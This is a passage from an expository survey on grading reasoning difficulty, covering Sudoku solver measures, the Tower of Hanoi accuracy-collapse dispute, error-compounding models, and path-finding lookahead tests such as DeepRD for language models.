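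A solver can make fewer guesses and still do more work. A version of the solver that also looked for groups of values that imply one another made fewer guesses but ran more slowly. In principle, a solver could avoid guessing by carrying out every possible resolution step, but t-dillon points out that this would produce a huge number of useless consequences.

### An easy puzzle and a hard one

*Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Aled Williams, 2026) compares several difficulty grades for the same puzzles. Singles alone are enough to solve one of the two puzzles below, but they leave 50 cells of the other empty. CP-SAT is Google's constraint solver. HiGHS is an optimiser that treats the puzzle as equations and inequalities over whole numbers. Its iterations are the small steps it takes to solve versions that also allow fractions.

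| Grade | SUD-17-0213 | SUD-18-0268 |
|---|---|---|
| Clues | 17 | 18 |
| Empty cells that singles fill | 64 of 64 | 13 of 63 |
| Guesses, if singles are the only rules | 0 | At least 1 |
| Branches in CP-SAT | 0 | 0 |
| HiGHS iterations to find the solution | 8,404 | 12,564 |
| HiGHS iterations to prove it unique | 16,367 | 0 |
| The same proof, with the known solution excluded by a different constraint | 26,357 | 14,783 |

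The puzzle that can be solved with singles alone looks slightly harder by clue count. HiGHS needed more iterations to find the solution of SUD-18-0268 but none to prove that it was the only one. When the same condition was written differently, the proof took 14,783 iterations. HiGHS simplifies a problem before it starts counting iterations, so it may have done work even when the count is zero.

CP-SAT's zero branch counts are also misleading. Its logs show that it probes before the main search starts, trying out values and propagating them. Probing involves much the same reasoning as a guess, but CP-SAT doesn't count it as a branch.

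### Agreement with human difficulty

Pelánek compared the grades with the average time people took to solve puzzles on two websites. One had 1,089 puzzles and apparently attracted mostly experts, who averaged 8 minutes. The other had 731 puzzles and attracted a more general public, who averaged 23 minutes. A correlation of 1 would mean that solving time rises exactly in line with the grade, and a correlation of 0 would mean that there is no linear relationship.

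| Grade | Expert site | General site |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of a backtracking search | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Number of clues | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Cells that stay fixed when some constraints are removed | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Number of possible next steps | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Refutation score | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Hardest technique in Sudoku Explainer | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Four grades combined | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Backtracking did even worse than counting clues, probably because people avoid systematic search. Technique grades did much better, but they can't distinguish between puzzles that need only singles, some of which take people more than twice as long as others. For these, Pelánek counted how many cells a player could fill at each of the first 20 to 30 steps. That count had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.80 with solving time. A player who can fill only two cells, rather than ten, has to search for them and has less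 freedom in the order of steps.

The grade based on fixed cells comes from the idea of the backbone in random constraint problems. Pelánek's program randomly deleted 45 of the rules requiring two particular cells to differ, then counted the cells that still had the same value in every solution. More cells stayed fixed in easy puzzles. This measure predicted solving times far better than backtracking did, even though it doesn't imitate human reasoning.

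Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan (2025), in *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty*, used difficulty labels instead of solving times. The study collected 1,320 puzzles from five websites and simulated a player who guesses at random and applies singles, naked twins and X-wings after each guess. The number of passes through these four techniques correlated well with the labels on four sites (rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.89) but hardly at all on the fifth, Extreme Sudoku. On that site, 81% of the puzzles had their clues in exactly the same cells as a puzzle from another difficulty level, compared with about 0.6% elsewhere, so its labels may not mean much.

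Agreement with difficulty labels is weaker evidence than agreement with solving times. Pelánek points out that computer programs generate and rate nearly all published puzzles, so a high correlation may only mean that two programs use similar rules. Labels can also reflect the hardest technique a puzzle requires rather than the amount of work it takes. On the site Sudoku of the Day, the four techniques alone solved 15% of the "Fiendish" puzzles and none of the "Diabolical" ones, but the Diabolical puzzles took slightly fewer passes on average (7.6 against 8.1).

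Williams's study shows how well a propagation grade predicts a solver's work, though it has no human data. Singles finished 29,658 of its 32,000 puzzles. A statistical model that used the number of cells that singles left unfilled, along with clue counts and other features, explained about 95% of the variation in the work CP-SAT did to find solutions. Much of that explanatory power came from separating puzzles that singles finish from those they don't. Among the unfinished puzzles, the model explained only about half the variation.

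On 64 much harder puzzles, singles couldn't fill a single cell, so this grade gave no information beyond the clue count. The solvers' difficulty rankings of these puzzles also differed, with a correlation of just 0.08 between HiGHS and CP-SAT for finding the solution.

### Why a grade depends on the rules allowed

Even the simple chain formula has no single depth. Propagation takes 1,000 rounds to get through a chain of 1,000 clauses. But resolution can also combine neighbouring clauses without knowing the value of any variable:

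(¬a ∨ b) and (¬b ∨ c) give (¬a ∨ c)

If a solver does this along the whole chain at once, each round halves the number of clauses. After ten rounds a single clause remains, which gives the value of the last variable. The solver still takes 999 resolution steps, but only ten of them have to happen one after another. The chain therefore has a depth of 1,000 under propagation but only ten under resolution.

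Changing a solver's rules can reverse the difficulty ranking of Sudoku puzzles. A very basic solver in t-dillon's comparison works through the cells in a fixed order and tries every digit that doesn't clash with those already placed. It made about 22 million guesses per puzzle on a collection of 17-clue puzzles, and about 240,000 on a collection of puzzles rated 11 or higher. The three fast solvers in the same comparison needed only one or two guesses per puzzle on the 17-clue collection, but well over a hundred on the other.

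The 17-clue puzzles contain many hidden singles, which the basic solver cannot use. Its rules are that every cell contains a digit and that no row, column or box repeats one. These rules imply that every row contains a 5, but propagation doesn't derive this. Suppose only one cell in a row can still hold a 5, but that cell could also hold a 3 or a 7. No rule about a single cell or a pair of cells then forces the 5. If we add the clause "the 5 is in the first cell of this row, or the second, or the third" and so on, eight of its nine literals are false, so propagation makes the last one true, which places the 5.

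The extra clauses don't change the puzzle's solution, but they can remove the need for search. In *Sudoku as a SAT problem*, Lynce and Ouaknine (2006) tested thousands of very hard puzzles with and without these redundant clauses. Inference without search performed poorly on the minimal set of clauses, but propagation alone solved about half the puzzles when the redundant clauses were added.

The missing fact, that nine cells with nine different digits must use every digit, is an example of the pigeonhole principle. People see this at once by counting. Resolution has no rule for counting, and Haken proved in 1985 that the length of its shortest proofs of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. So a problem whose shortest resolution proof is extremely long can still have a very short proof in a system that allows counting.

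The order of guesses also matters, even when the rules stay the same. On another collection, t-dillon made the basic solver always choose the cell with the fewest possible digits, and its average number of guesses fell from 1.4 million to 647. Changes with no logical significance can also affect how much work a solver does. When Williams relabeled the digits of one puzzle in different ways, the number of iterations HiGHS needed to prove uniqueness ranged from 0 to 15,563. In another case, adding a correct clue raised the number of iterations needed to find the solution from 5,690 to 55,415.

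The depth a problem requires depends on the rules the solver may use, so a claim about depth has to specify them. Let d(P, R) be the smallest number of dependent steps that solve problem P using the rules R. Adding a rule to R leaves the old solutions available, so it can reduce d but never increase it. A proof that d(P, R) is at least 20 therefore applies only to solvers restricted to R. A solver that has a stronger rule, or that guesses the answer, may need fewer steps.

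This makes it harder to interpret a language model's success on a problem with a high grade. If the model writes fewer steps than the grade requires, it may have used a shortcut, but it may also have used a sound rule that the grade didn't account for. An experimenter can partly reduce this ambiguity by choosing problems whose shortest resolution proofs are long, because the length of the shortest proof sets a minimum number of steps for every DPLL solver, whatever order it guesses in. But a model could still add XOR equations together or use a counting argument, and either can replace an exponentially long resolution proof with a short one.

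## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles scaled by size

An experimenter has to run a solver on a problem to grade it by conflicts or proof length. Enlarging a familiar puzzle is easier. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* and found that reasoning models' accuracy fell from near-perfect on some small versions to almost zero on larger ones. The paper started a public dispute over whether the models had failed to reason or the test was faulty.

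### Four puzzles and a collapse in accuracy

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N discs to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a disc on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (N+1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs in a two-person boat |
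| Blocks World | Rearrange N stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a close relative that doesn't write long chains of thought. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. All the models date from the winter of 2024–25. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. It accepted any valid solution, even if it wasn't the shortest, but a single illegal move failed the whole answer.

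On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was almost perfect with five discs. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, puts Claude's accuracy at under 80% with seven discs and almost zero with eight.

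The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, even though most were far below their token limits. A model that was still searching should have continued to write more as the puzzles grew, until it reached its limit. The drop suggests the models stopped working through the puzzles, but it doesn't explain why.

Shojaee and colleagues also added an algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take much less computation than finding one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the standard recursive procedure, which produces every move. The Checkers Jumping prompt contained a backtracking search that tries every slide and jump from each position, so a model that followed it still had to do the search. Only the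 Hanoi version tested whether a model could carry out a known sequence of steps, and the models may well have already learned that algorithm.

### Why solution length doesn't measure search

The number of moves in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disc, but a fixed rule generates them all. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disc moves one peg along, always in the same direction, wrapping around at the end of the row. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. The starting direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. Someone who follows this rule never has to guess or backtrack, however many discs there are.

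The moves don't have to be worked out in order. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, use the fact that the binary form of a move's number shows which disc to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The move's number also determines which pegs the disc moves between. So 2^N − 1, the number of moves for N discs, measures how much a model has to write, but the inference needed for any one move can be short.

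River Crossing has shorter solutions but requires choices. With three pairs and a two-person boat, there are 21 possible groups for the first crossing, and nine of them are legal. Three of those nine send an actor alone, which makes no progress because the same actor has to bring the boat back, and the player can see this only by thinking ahead.

The search is still small. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 2^(2N+1) arrangements of N pairs and a boat, or 128 for three pairs. The safety rule leaves only 44. The people can be arranged in 16 ways with all the agents on the same bank, and in six more with the agents split and every actor with their own agent. The boat can be on either side, which doubles the total. An eight-disc Tower of Hanoi has 3⁸ = 6,561 legal arrangements.

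Claude typically made its first error around move 100 in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but around move 4 in River Crossing with three pairs. We would expect this from a model that follows learned rules well and searches badly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that River Crossing examples are rarer in training data, and caution against comparing difficulty between puzzles. Their data can't distinguish these explanations, because the puzzles differ in both familiarity and the amount of search they require.

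### How small errors compound

The Tower of Hanoi success rates below come from the earlier formula for independent errors, (1−ε)^k, where ε is the error rate per move and k is the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
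| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the success rate. If accuracy per move stays at 99.9%, success falls from 77% with eight discs to 2% with twelve. A steep fall on a graph of accuracy against discs can therefore happen without any sudden loss of ability.

Measuring progress in discs makes it look slow, because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. If the error rate per move falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of moves a model can complete without error half the time rises from 69 to 693. In Tower of Hanoi, that tenfold increase adds only about three discs.

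But a constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the collapse Shojaee and colleagues found. If Claude solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, it should have solved about 64% of the eight-disc puzzles at a constant rate. It solved almost none. The first error would also tend to come at the same point in puzzles of any size, but Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs and got past move 100 with ten. Its error rate per move seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle.

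Raju and Netrapalli also found that the simple formula fitted their data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a long text and are correlated with one another, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: r, related to the noise per token, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

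accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If we set r so that accuracy is 80% at 127 moves, the formula gives 99.9% at 63 moves and 33% at 255. A constant error rate would give 89% and 64%. Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops faster.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle. They gave the models the binary rule and labelled the discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and their formula fitted the curves well. They take this as evidence that accumulated errors caused the collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning. However, a version of the formula that assumed uncorrelated errors fitted the data about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for their account of the cause.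 The experiment does show that accuracy can collapse when the model has nothing to search for.

Models normally choose tokens with some randomness, and Shojaee and colleagues ruled this out as a source of error. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it never solved the eight-disc puzzle, though it had solved it 18% of the time with random sampling. Compounding errors remain a possible explanation, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

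*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found another reason for accuracy to fall on long tasks. Models become more likely to make mistakes when the text already contains their own errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering had less of it. This effect can't explain the first error in a solution unless the model had already made mistakes in its reasoning.

### Lawsen's comment and the replies

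The best-known criticism of the Apple paper is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025) quotes a later post in which Lawsen describes it as "obvious satire" that people took for serious research. Marcus dismisses it for this reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But Kellogg notes that it identified real problems with the Apple paper, so its objections are worth considering one by one.

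Its clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted them as failures. In a revised version, they restricted the analysis to five pairs or fewer. They argue that their conclusion stands because most models already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per Hanoi move, so eight discs need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both within the 64,000-token limit. An earlier version of the comment had put the largest puzzle that would fit at about seven discs, assuming that models rewrote the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Lawsen dropped that assumption and argued instead that models stop before reaching the limit, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making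 this too long".

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, made a similar argument. According to The Decoder, Chan sees the drop in tokens as good judgment by models that recognise their limits and look for alternatives to writing out thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move in an eight-disc puzzle usually came around move 40 or 50. A decision to stop early could explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near the beginning. Path-finding tests can avoid the problem by asking for a short answer that still takes a lot of search.

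Lawsen also asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were highly accurate when asked for a short function that solves 15 discs, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. So the models could state the rule, but they could have memorised this textbook program, and the computer that runs it, not the model, applies the rule. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

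The comment's last objection is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, but finding the shortest solution to a Blocks World puzzle is NP-hard. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked models for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

### Giving the model one part at a time

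Long answers are probably not the only problem, because models can still fail when the puzzle is broken into parts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Hanoi moves at a time and gave it the resulting position before each new request. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four discs, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth between positions.

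Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found the opposite in River Crossing after excluding the unsolvable versions. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The 100-pair puzzle is easy because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, which leaves one more pair on the far side each time. Each actor stays with their own agent, so the routine never breaks the safety rule, and it finishes in 197 crossings. The smaller puzzle takes more search because its boat holds only three people. Two pairs can't cross together, so the player has to find a safe way to separate actors from their agents.

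*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which took 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model handled one move. The system sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded responses that showed signs of being unreliable. Voting works well when errors are rare and random. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a simple majority vote among seven answers is wrong only about once in three million moves.

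But some errors are systematic. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open models on single moves, with the optimal strategy in the prompt. In Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few moves in the larger puzzles it was wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern at 15 checkers per side. Voting doesn't help with such moves, because most votes go to the same wrong answer.

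On these moves, the models usually left out a checker or added one when copying a long row of the same colour. They had chosen a legal move but wrote down the wrong position. Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves at a time and voted across overlapping predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate at 13 checkers per side from 0 to 76%, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 per side, which take 323 moves. So a model can fail a large puzzle because of a copying error, even when it has the strategy and doesn't need to search.

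### "Phase transitions" in model accuracy

Some researchers describe a sudden fall in accuracy as a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water freezing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the term to logic problems in *Logical Phase Transitions*. They score each problem by adding the number of steps in its reasoning chain to a count of its logical operators, weighted by type. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma families, two small versions of GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek V3.1. Accuracy held steady over some ranges of the score and dropped sharply over others, eventually to the level of random guessing.

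Unlike the satisfiability threshold, which is a property of random formulas, the transitions that Zhang and colleagues describe are properties of a model's accuracy and depend on how the problems' complexity is scored. The score includes a mathematical transformation that they chose partly to fit the observed results. Such a transformation can make a gradual decline look sudden by stretching or compressing the horizontal axis. When they grouped the problems into low, medium and high complexity, Qwen2.5-7B with written steps scored 76%, 58% and 39%, which could equally be a steady decline. Their complexity score also doesn't measure search, because a problem with many operators may need only propagation.

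### Long proofs that a computer has checked

By late 2026, AI systems had produced long mathematical proofs that were correct throughout. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central open question in group theory. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. People used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

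Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid, so it is as strict as the puzzle simulator. These results therefore show that the failures of early 2025 didn't reflect a general inability of language models to produce long, correct derivations.

A proof checker can also keep errors from compounding. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without correction, about one attempt in 22,000 would be fully correct. If the checker flags each wrong step and the model can redo it, about ten corrections are enough. The models in the Apple experiment had no such feedback. Readers also can't tell from a finished Lean proof how many drafts the checker rejected.

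It is harder to tell how well models search without help. OpenAI says the Lean versions came after the arguments, which suggests the model found the arguments without Lean's guidance. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry without a surrounding system to search through proof strategies. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

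The ten results are also a selection, so they don't give a success rate. And nobody could have known the inference depth of an open problem's proof in advance. The model may have searched through many possibilities, or it may have found an idea that made most of the search unnecessary.

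## Path-finding with a set lookahead

In a path-finding problem, the solver is given a list of one-way links between numbered nodes and must find a route from a start node to a goal node. The experimenter can set how far ahead the solver must look to choose the first step. By contrast, enlarging a puzzle such as Tower of Hanoi makes the answer longer but does not necessarily make any single move harder to choose.

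Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, give a small example with five links:

(2, 3) (4, 1) (3, 6) (5, 4) (5, 3)

The start is node 5 and the goal is node 6. Node 5 has links to nodes 3 and 4, so the solver has to choose between them. Breadth-first search follows every route from the start at once, one link per round. The first round reaches nodes 3 and 4, neither of which is the goal. The second round reaches node 6 through node 3, and node 1 through node 4. The search therefore needs two rounds to find that the correct first step is to node 3.

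The lookahead is the number of rounds needed to determine the correct next step, which is 2 in this example. The search stops when it reaches the goal. It also stops if every route to the nodes it has just reached begins with the same step, because any route to the goal must then begin with that step too.

Lookahead can therefore be much smaller than the distance to the goal. Adding the links (6, 7), (7, 8) and (8, 9) and making node 9 the goal raises the distance from 2 to 5. Node 1 is a dead end, so the third round reaches only node 7, which is reached through node 3, and the search can stop. The lookahead is 3, and it would still be 3 if the goal were a thousand links further away.

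On a chain, where every node has a single outgoing link, the lookahead is always 1. There is only one possible next step, however far away the goal is. A chain of 1,000 nodes would count as very hard if difficulty were measured by distance, although solving it requires no search.

Like the other grades, lookahead assumes particular rules, in this case that the solver works forward from the start. In the five-link example, a solver that works backward from node 6 finds that only node 3 leads there. Two nodes lead into node 3, but one of them is the start, so the solver finds the route without looking at node 4. A good generator also has to block this shortcut.

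### Why an older test needed little search

NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark, includes path-finding problems whose difficulty levels are based on the number of nodes. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave the hard ones to newer models and asked for a full route. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which aren't reasoning models, scored 75% and 79%.

These graphs have at least 26 nodes, but they need very little lookahead. The benchmark's generator links each pair of nodes with a fixed probability p. In a random graph of this kind with N nodes, the average distance between two nodes is approximately

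(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. The hard problems have N of at least 26 and p of at least 0.3. With exactly those values, the formula gives

(3.258 − 0.577) / 2.054 + 0.5 ≈ 1.8

Lookahead can't exceed the distance to the goal, so its average is at most about 1.8. Larger or denser graphs don't help, because the formula gives even shorter distances for them. Each node has nearly eight links on average, and two steps are enough to reach most of the graph. A model can do well on this test with almost no search.

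### Small transformers trained to search

Random graphs also make poor training data for search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues introduced the lookahead measure and trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next node on a path to the goal. They generated new graphs throughout training and removed any that were also in the test set.

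Choosing the links at random mostly produced graphs with a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 were extremely unlikely. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these problems had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5, which occurred in its training data.

Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a generator that produces every lookahead equally often. For a lookahead of L, it creates a correct route of L links and adds wrong branches that are at least as long. Without further additions, every node would have at most one incoming link, so a model could trace the route backward from the goal. To prevent this, the generator adds extra nodes with several links in and out, and a chain that leads into the start.

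A model trained on these balanced graphs, with lookaheads of up to 20, was nearly perfect on balanced, random and star-shaped test graphs. A model trained on lookaheads of only up to 12 could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers changed individual attention weights and checked which changes affected the answer. They then traced what information the important weights carried. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. For example, if one layer has recorded that node 1 leads to node 3 and node 3 leads to node 5, the next can record that node 1 leads to node 5.

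Each merge can double the distance covered, so five rounds could cover up to 32 links. The researchers call this pattern path merging, and found it in almost all the examples they analysed from trained models, but not in an untrained model. Like path merging, resolution saves steps when it combines neighbouring clauses along a chain.

The trained models didn't always merge the largest sets available. They had more layers than their training problems required, so they could solve those problems without doubling the distance every time. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed above 14. If so, a model that really does search can still fail suddenly on deeper problems, even when no token limit applies.

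The researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points at each graph size, using 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of models that learned the task fell almost to zero. Making the models larger didn't solve this. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models made faster progress early in training, but size had no clear relationship to how much training a model needed to learn the task.

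Having the model write out its steps helped only partly. In one version, the model wrote out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, predicting one node at a time. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but larger graphs still took more training. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more total computation, because each example took much more computation to process.

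Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search. That is a strong claim to base on such small models, and they acknowledge that search might emerge in much larger ones. Their results are better evidence about what transformers learn easily than about what they can represent. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) includes a construction in which a transformer with k layers (three or more) handles lookaheads of up to 1 + 2^(k−3) without writing out intermediate steps, which is 9 for six layers and 513 for twelve. These figures aren't general upper limits, since the six-layer models of Saparov and colleagues reached a lookahead of 20.

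### The Deep Reasoning Dataset

Rameshkumar and colleagues adapted this generator to test full-sized language models. Their Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, contains 2,220 problems. The lookahead ranges from 2 to 800, and the start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 outgoing links, each of which begins a separate branch. Only one branch leads to the goal, and the wrong ones are at least as long as the correct route. The generator shuffles the node numbers so that they contain no clues to the correct route.

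The researchers presented the same graphs in two forms. In the graph form, the model gets a list of links and must write out the full route. In the proof form, each link becomes a sentence with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model must name only the next step in a proof. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, in versions from August 2024 to May 2025. They also tested the full o3 model (April 2025) on a few of the hardest settings.

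| | Graph form | Proof form |
|---|---|---|
| Answer required | Full route | Next step only |
| Lookahead at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed | About 100 to 200 | About 16 to 32 |
| Accuracy at high lookahead | Close to 0 | Close to 1/B, where B is the number of branches |

Accuracy fell abruptly as the lookahead grew in both forms of the task, and it fell at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than GPT-4o and V3. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the routes when there were two branches and none when there were more.

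The two forms ended at different levels because guessing helps in only one of them. A model that picks one of B branches at random names the correct next step with probability 1/B, which is 50% for two branches and about 6% for sixteen. It has practically no chance of guessing a route of several hundred links. When Rameshkumar and colleagues scored GPT-4o on only the next step in the graph form, its accuracy with two branches also settled at around 50%.

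GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on the difficult proofs, but the researchers suspect that it was guessing more often, because it wrote fewer than ten tokens per answer on average. V3 wrote long justifications and scored lower.

We can correct for guessing with a simple formula. If a model works out a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/B

and therefore k = (aB − 1)/(B − 1). An accuracy of 60% corresponds to k = 20% with two branches, but 47% with four.

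The correction is unreliable for any single setting, because DeepRD has only ten problems for each combination of lookahead and branches. With two branches, a model that guesses every time gets eight or more out of ten right about 5% of the time. With sixteen branches, it gets all ten wrong about half the time, the same score as a model that always fails. The evidence for guessing comes from accuracy staying near 1/B across many lookaheads.

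Output limits, the main point of dispute over the Apple puzzles, probably don't explain the reasoning models' collapse. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, although GPT-4o and V3 did more often. The models wrote more tokens as the lookahead increased to a medium level and fewer beyond that, much as in the Apple experiment. Path-finding answers are also far shorter than the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions, because the route's length grows only in proportion to the lookahead.

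Most practical problems may not need this much lookahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated lookaheads for pairs of nodes in large real-world networks, including one of facts from Wikidata and a collection covering subjects such as biomedicine. A lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. They also compared their results with a collection of mathematical proofs, using the number of lines in place of lookahead. Half the proofs have more than about 16 lines, and a quarter have more than about 32. These counts probably overstate how much search the proofs require, because a line can follow directly from the one before.

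### Missing search or faulty lookup

To search one of these graphs, a model has to choose which branches to explore and return to the others if those don't reach the goal. At every node, it also has to find the outgoing links in a long shuffled list, which is a separate skill from search. Weakness in either skill lowers accuracy.

Rameshkumar and colleagues tested models on chains of 2 to 1,536 nodes, which require no search. The models did much better than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped on long chains. When the researchers listed the links in the order of the route, all the models were nearly perfect.

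They interpret this as a limit on reasoning rather than on tokens. The ordered lists do show that the models could write out long routes. But a chain has no wrong turns, so failure on a shuffled chain can't come from bad search. The models more likely lost their place or failed to find the next link. The ordered version doesn't test lookup, because a model can copy the list from top to bottom without checking where each link leads.

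R1's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. The researchers read 20 answers in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, and 20 in which it gave an incorrect path. The graphs had three branches and lookaheads of at least 300.

| Error in R1's reasoning | "No path" answers | Incorrect paths |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a listed link at an intermediate node | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Missed a branch at the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
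| Invented a link | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In 11 of the 20 incorrect paths, R1 both missed a real link and invented another. After missing a link, it usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. In one example, it considered the link it needed and then wrote that the link was not listed.

R1 was therefore following links and exploring branches, at least in these examples, but with faulty information about the graph. Even a low error rate would be enough to cause the collapse. If a model has an independent 0.5% chance of missing each link on the correct route, it finds a 150-link route only 47% of the time and a 300-link route 22% of the time.

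Missed links could also explain why the models wrote less on the hardest problems. If longer lists make links easier to miss, branches will seem to end sooner and the model will have less left to explore, so it may write fewer tokens without having given up.

The proof form gives another reason to suspect lookup. It uses the same graphs and requires a shorter answer, yet accuracy collapsed at a much lower lookahead. Both forms require the same amount of search, so the difference must come from how the problem is written or how the model approaches it. Sentences with invented words are longer than pairs of numbers and probably harder to scan. The models may also have guessed more often when they had to give only one word.

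The effect of branches is harder to interpret because adding branches requires more search but also makes the list longer. At a lookahead of 100, a graph with two branches has at least 200 links and one with sixteen has at least 1,600. A fairer comparison would add unrelated links to the graphs with fewer branches until all the lists were equally long. Another test would keep the branches but group the links by starting node, which would make lookup easier without changing the search.

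Faulty lookup is only a partial excuse for the models, because a careful solver would reread the list before concluding that there was no path. But DeepRD shows only that path-finding in these models broke down on large problems, and it can't show that they lacked the ability to search. The researchers also examined only R1's reasoning by hand, and OpenAI doesn't reveal the reasoning of o3 or o3-mini.

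### Questions with a known number of hops

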